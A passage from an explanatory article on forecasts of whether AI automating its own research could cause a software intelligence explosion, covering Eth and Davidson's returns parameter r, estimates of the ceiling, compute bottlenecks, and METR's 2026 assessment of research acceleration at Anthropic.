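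These limits apply to the guarantee for the worst network. Goemans and Williamson's method often finds much better cuts on ordinary networks, and the proof does not rule out other programs that find even better ones.

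## Forecasts of how far software alone can carry AI, 2013 to November 2026

Hardness proofs apply to well-defined problems such as Max-Cut, and nobody has one for the task of building a better AI. Forecasters have instead tried to estimate how much further progress an AI could get from each improvement to its own software. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. Better algorithms let an AI do more thinking, which it can use to find still better algorithms. Progress accelerates if each gain leads to a larger one, but dies away if each leads to a smaller one, like a nuclear reaction in which each splitting atom splits fewer than one other on average.

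Yudkowsky could not measure this return, so he used indirect evidence such as human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years while natural selection kept favouring larger ones, which suggests that extra brain tissue did not quickly stop being useful. This is weak evidence about a feedback loop, because our ancestors were not redesigning their own brains. He proposed that people on each side of the debate write down explicit curves for the returns, so that historical evidence could rule some out.

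### A model of AI doing AI research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) write down such a curve for AI software. They assume that AI can do all the work of AI researchers and that the amount of hardware stays fixed, then ask whether progress would speed up (a software intelligence explosion) or fizzle out.

Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. But if the second takes only three papers and the third 4.5, those doublings take 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so in the model any number of them fits into eight months.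 Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but because the number of researchers doubles each time, progress speeds up if the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows if it grows by more.

The full model replaces papers with r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software counts as twice as good when it lets the same chips do twice as much useful thinking, whether because the AI systems need less computing power or because they are more capable. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as good.

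In symbols, software quality S grows as R^r, where R is the total research so far. Doubling S requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. While people do the research, the field has to keep growing to maintain its pace. Once AI does it, the research workforce doubles whenever S does, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is above 1, each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before.

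Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, so the first four take 1, 1.19, 1.41 and 1.68 months, and the tenth takes almost five months. If r is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last, so the first four take 1, 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71 months, and the tenth takes 11 days.

Progress that fizzles can still be fast at first. With r at 0.8, software improves 64-fold in just under ten months. Eth and Davidson calculate that even with r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly similar to the current yearly gain from software and hardware together.

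The starting doubling time of one month is a guess. They estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. They expect that to fall to a month or two because a company with enough chips to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and millions within a few years. However, if an AI needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

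### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, by comparing the growth in software efficiency with the growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, mostly from work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
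| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate of r for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant, has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so the data allow either an explosion or a fizzle. It also measures research effort by the number of people publishing papers, which ignores changes in their skill and equipment. Epoch AI's early analysis suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

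The estimated r for linear programming, one of the sceptic's examples in 2011, is slightly above 1. But r may change over time within a field. Yearly gains from better solvers were much smaller after 2001, which is consistent with a constant r only if growth in research effort also slowed sharply.

The estimate for algorithms in general is the least reliable. Eth and Davidson took Sherry and Thompson's median improvement of 28% a year and divided it by 7%, the approximate growth rate of programming jobs and computer science degrees. But the 28% applies to inputs of a billion items. For a million items the median was 15%, which gives an r of about 2, and for a thousand items it was 6%, which gives an r slightly less than 1. The same study can therefore support values of r above or below the threshold.

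Eth and Davidson then adjust r upwards for gains that these measurements miss. Improvements made after training, such as letting a model use tools, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. Improvements in what models can do, rather than how efficiently they do it, might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while hardware was growing. These adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to determine the answer.

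### How much room is left

The doublings in this model can't continue forever, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much. The closer algorithms already are to optimal, the fewer doublings remain. The model represents diminishing returns with r, which determines how quickly research reaches the limit. The table shows the time needed for 10 doublings (about a 1,000-fold improvement) and for 20 (about a million-fold), if the first takes a month and r stays constant.

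| r | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 years | 87,000 years |
| 0.8 | 2 years | 14 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

If r is 1.2, raising the ceiling from 10 doublings to 20 makes the final software 1,000 times better and adds only two months. If r is 0.8, the second ten doublings take almost 12 years, and companies would build many generations of new chips in that time. If r is 0.5, a high ceiling makes almost no practical difference.

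A sceptic can therefore doubt an explosion either because the ceiling is low or because r is low, and each claim needs its own evidence. The 2011 argument was mainly about the ceiling. If a laboratory could improve only its training code, and perfect code would be 2.5 times faster (about 1.3 doublings), an explosion with r at 1.2 would end in less than six weeks and achieve little. But the relevant ceiling covers every possible way of learning, not just faster code for one method, and no lower bound applies to that.

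Eth and Davidson point out that r has to fall to zero at the limits, so progress would slow as it neared the ceiling, and the last doublings would take longer than in the table. They call the distance to those limits tremendously uncertain.

The most common way to estimate this distance is to compare AI training with human learning. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain, with 10^15 as a central figure. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at the central figure a person reaches adult expertise with about 10^24 operations. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, or 500 times as many, which suggests room for about nine doublings in efficiency. Carlsmith's full range gives anywhere from two to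 sixteen doublings.

Even that range understates the uncertainty. Grok 4 covers far more subjects than any person, but people handle many long, unfamiliar projects better, so the two did not reach the same standard. It is also unclear how much of evolution's work on the human brain to count.

There is also little reason to think that humans are at the limit. Eth and Davidson argue that people are probably the first animals clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible, and that the wide range of human ability gives no sign of a nearby ceiling. If they are right, the comparison with humans gives something closer to a minimum. Humans learn from 100,000 times less text, which suggests a larger gap of about 17 doublings. But a method that learned from less text might need more computation for each word.

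In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden combined guesses about the starting speed, r and the ceiling. They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If larger training runs contribute a fivefold gain each year and better software a threefold gain, or 15-fold together, three years of progress is about 12 doublings and ten years is about 39. The larger forecast therefore requires a ceiling far above what the comparison with human learning can support.

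### Does software progress need more chips?

Researchers use chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models, so fixed hardware could limit how much a growing number of AI researchers can achieve. The historical estimates of r can't show whether it would, because computing power grew throughout the periods they cover.

MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* concludes that some of the growth in efficiency may not have come from research effort, because Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain in language models depended on larger training runs. If half the doublings in image recognition also came from larger computers, the estimate of r falls from 1.4 to 0.7, and the forecast changes from explosive progress to progress that fizzles out.

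In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes an error in the opposite direction. Earlier estimates of r for language models assumed that software efficiency grew threefold a year, while he thinks it grows about tenfold. This correction would raise the number of doublings a year from 1.6 to 3.3, and so roughly double r. He finds the net effect unclear, but thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before looking into the question.

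Adding the need for experiments to the model can turn acceleration into a slowdown. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and experiments, so that its pace grows as the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of experiments. If software doubles the number of researchers but the number of experiments stays the same, research becomes only 1.41 times as fast. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes 26% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

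Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a company can train a model of a given quality with half the computation, it can run twice as many experiments at that quality on the same chips. In the modified model, this brings the threshold back down to 1. But this holds only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments on models of a fixed quality. If they have to test each idea on the best model their chips can train, every experiment still takes as many chips as before.

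Evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. According to Eth and Davidson, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Training models to reason at length would also probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2. These observations are compatible, because predicting how a known method will scale is easier than finding out which new methods will scale well.

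In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used about a decade of spending data from four AI companies to estimate whether researchers and computing power can replace each other. In their basic model, the two can replace each other, which would allow an intelligence explosion. They got the opposite result when they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models. The data cover too few companies and years to show which assumption is right.

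Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in computing power drives algorithmic progress. It implies that if computing power grew more slowly, so would the length of task that AI can complete. The model assumes that software alone can't cause an explosion, so it can't be evidence against one. It fits the record from 2019 to 2025 because computing power and task length both grew at steady rates, which also makes it impossible to tell from that record how much of the progress would have happened without the extra chips.

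Automated researchers might also get more out of the chips they had by looking for mistakes before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the result is clear, or working on methods such as prompting, which need little computation. Ho doubts that large improvements of this kind are easy to find, because people would probably have found them already. He thinks better training data and practice tasks may depend less on scale. If AI research became fully automated, he sees about a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold within a year. In Eth and Davidson's basic model, with a first doubling of one month, an r of 1.07 would be enough to produce that, so a small error in r can greatly change the forecast.

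Training time is a separate constraint. A run can last months, during which the AI researchers have to keep using the previous version. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the total time stays under 20 months, however many runs there are. At 75%, it stays under eight months. Efficiency used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, so progress would accelerate less. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the path from automated research to superhuman AI up to three times as long, which would still allow an explosion.

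### What METR found at Anthropic

In the summer and autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on November 5. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to internal test scores, data on training and about 15 interviews with staff.

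METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up was 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index of many benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

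METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. But computation was still growing, so the doubled pace includes gains from hardware. If the old pace was a 15-fold gain each year, fivefold from hardware and threefold from software, the doubled pace is 225-fold (15 × 15). With hardware still contributing fivefold, software would have to contribute 45-fold, or 5.5 doublings a year instead of 1.6. This assumes that Anthropic's hardware followed the industry's trend and that the index responds to more computation and to better software in the same way.

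According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than earlier ones, which may have caused a one-off jump. Allowing for that, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. By the same calculation, software would then contribute about a ninefold gain a year, still well above the earlier threefold. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic removed from the public version. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the finding with public data but ended up convinced of it.

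The index might also exaggerate the improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, shows how hard it is to identify the cause of such a change. Models trained to reason improved two to three times as fast as others on three of its four measures, and the fourth showed no acceleration. But companies had begun using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

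METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Most of this came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. According to Rodriguez, by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Anthropic had therefore not reached the full automation assumed in Eth and Davidson's model, and the agents doing this work needed their own chips. In July, METR (2026) had noted that estimating AI's contribution to progress also requires estimating the contributions of human researchers and training computation.

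A doubled pace therefore doesn't give a value for r, but it is useful evidence about the ceiling. If software contributed a 9- to 45-fold gain over the year, then in October 2025 there was still room for at least three to five more doublings, even at a company whose researchers already had strong reasons to look for them.

METR also saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computation for training and experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view changed several times during the investigation. The finding concerns a company that keeps adding hardware, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

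Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that estimate was accurate and the company moved only twice as fast, something other than staff time must have been limiting its progress, which could fit the argument about experiments. But the figure comes largely from informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, and staff may have overestimated the benefit.

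Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing exactly what drove the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

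### Anthropic's threshold and the forecasts for 2027

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks the public report understated the acceleration.

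On November 10, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast by people with unusually good information. It doesn't separate software gains from hardware gains or estimate what Anthropic could achieve with the chips it already has.

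The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new predictions the same day in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group used METR's estimates of a twofold speed-up and an 80% share for AI to calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. This put AI five months ahead of AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world without AI. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

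One new piece of evidence changed the forecasts substantially. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their predictions had barely changed. In their preferred method, they estimated how often the extra speed that AI gives programmers doubles, then extended the trend. For example, a programmer working at twice the normal speed has an extra speed of 1, which doubles to 2 and then to 4, for total speeds of three and five times normal. The trend depends heavily on recent measurements, so an error in METR's figures would shift the forecast dates.

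The AI Futures Project's model measures progress in effective computation, which combines more chips with better software. Its predictions assume that companies keep buying hardware, so they don't test whether better software alone could produce the same progress. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would bring the full automation that Eth and Davidson's model starts from. Whether progress then sped up on fixed hardware would depend on r and the number of doublings left, and neither Anthropic's statement nor the new forecasts measure those directly.
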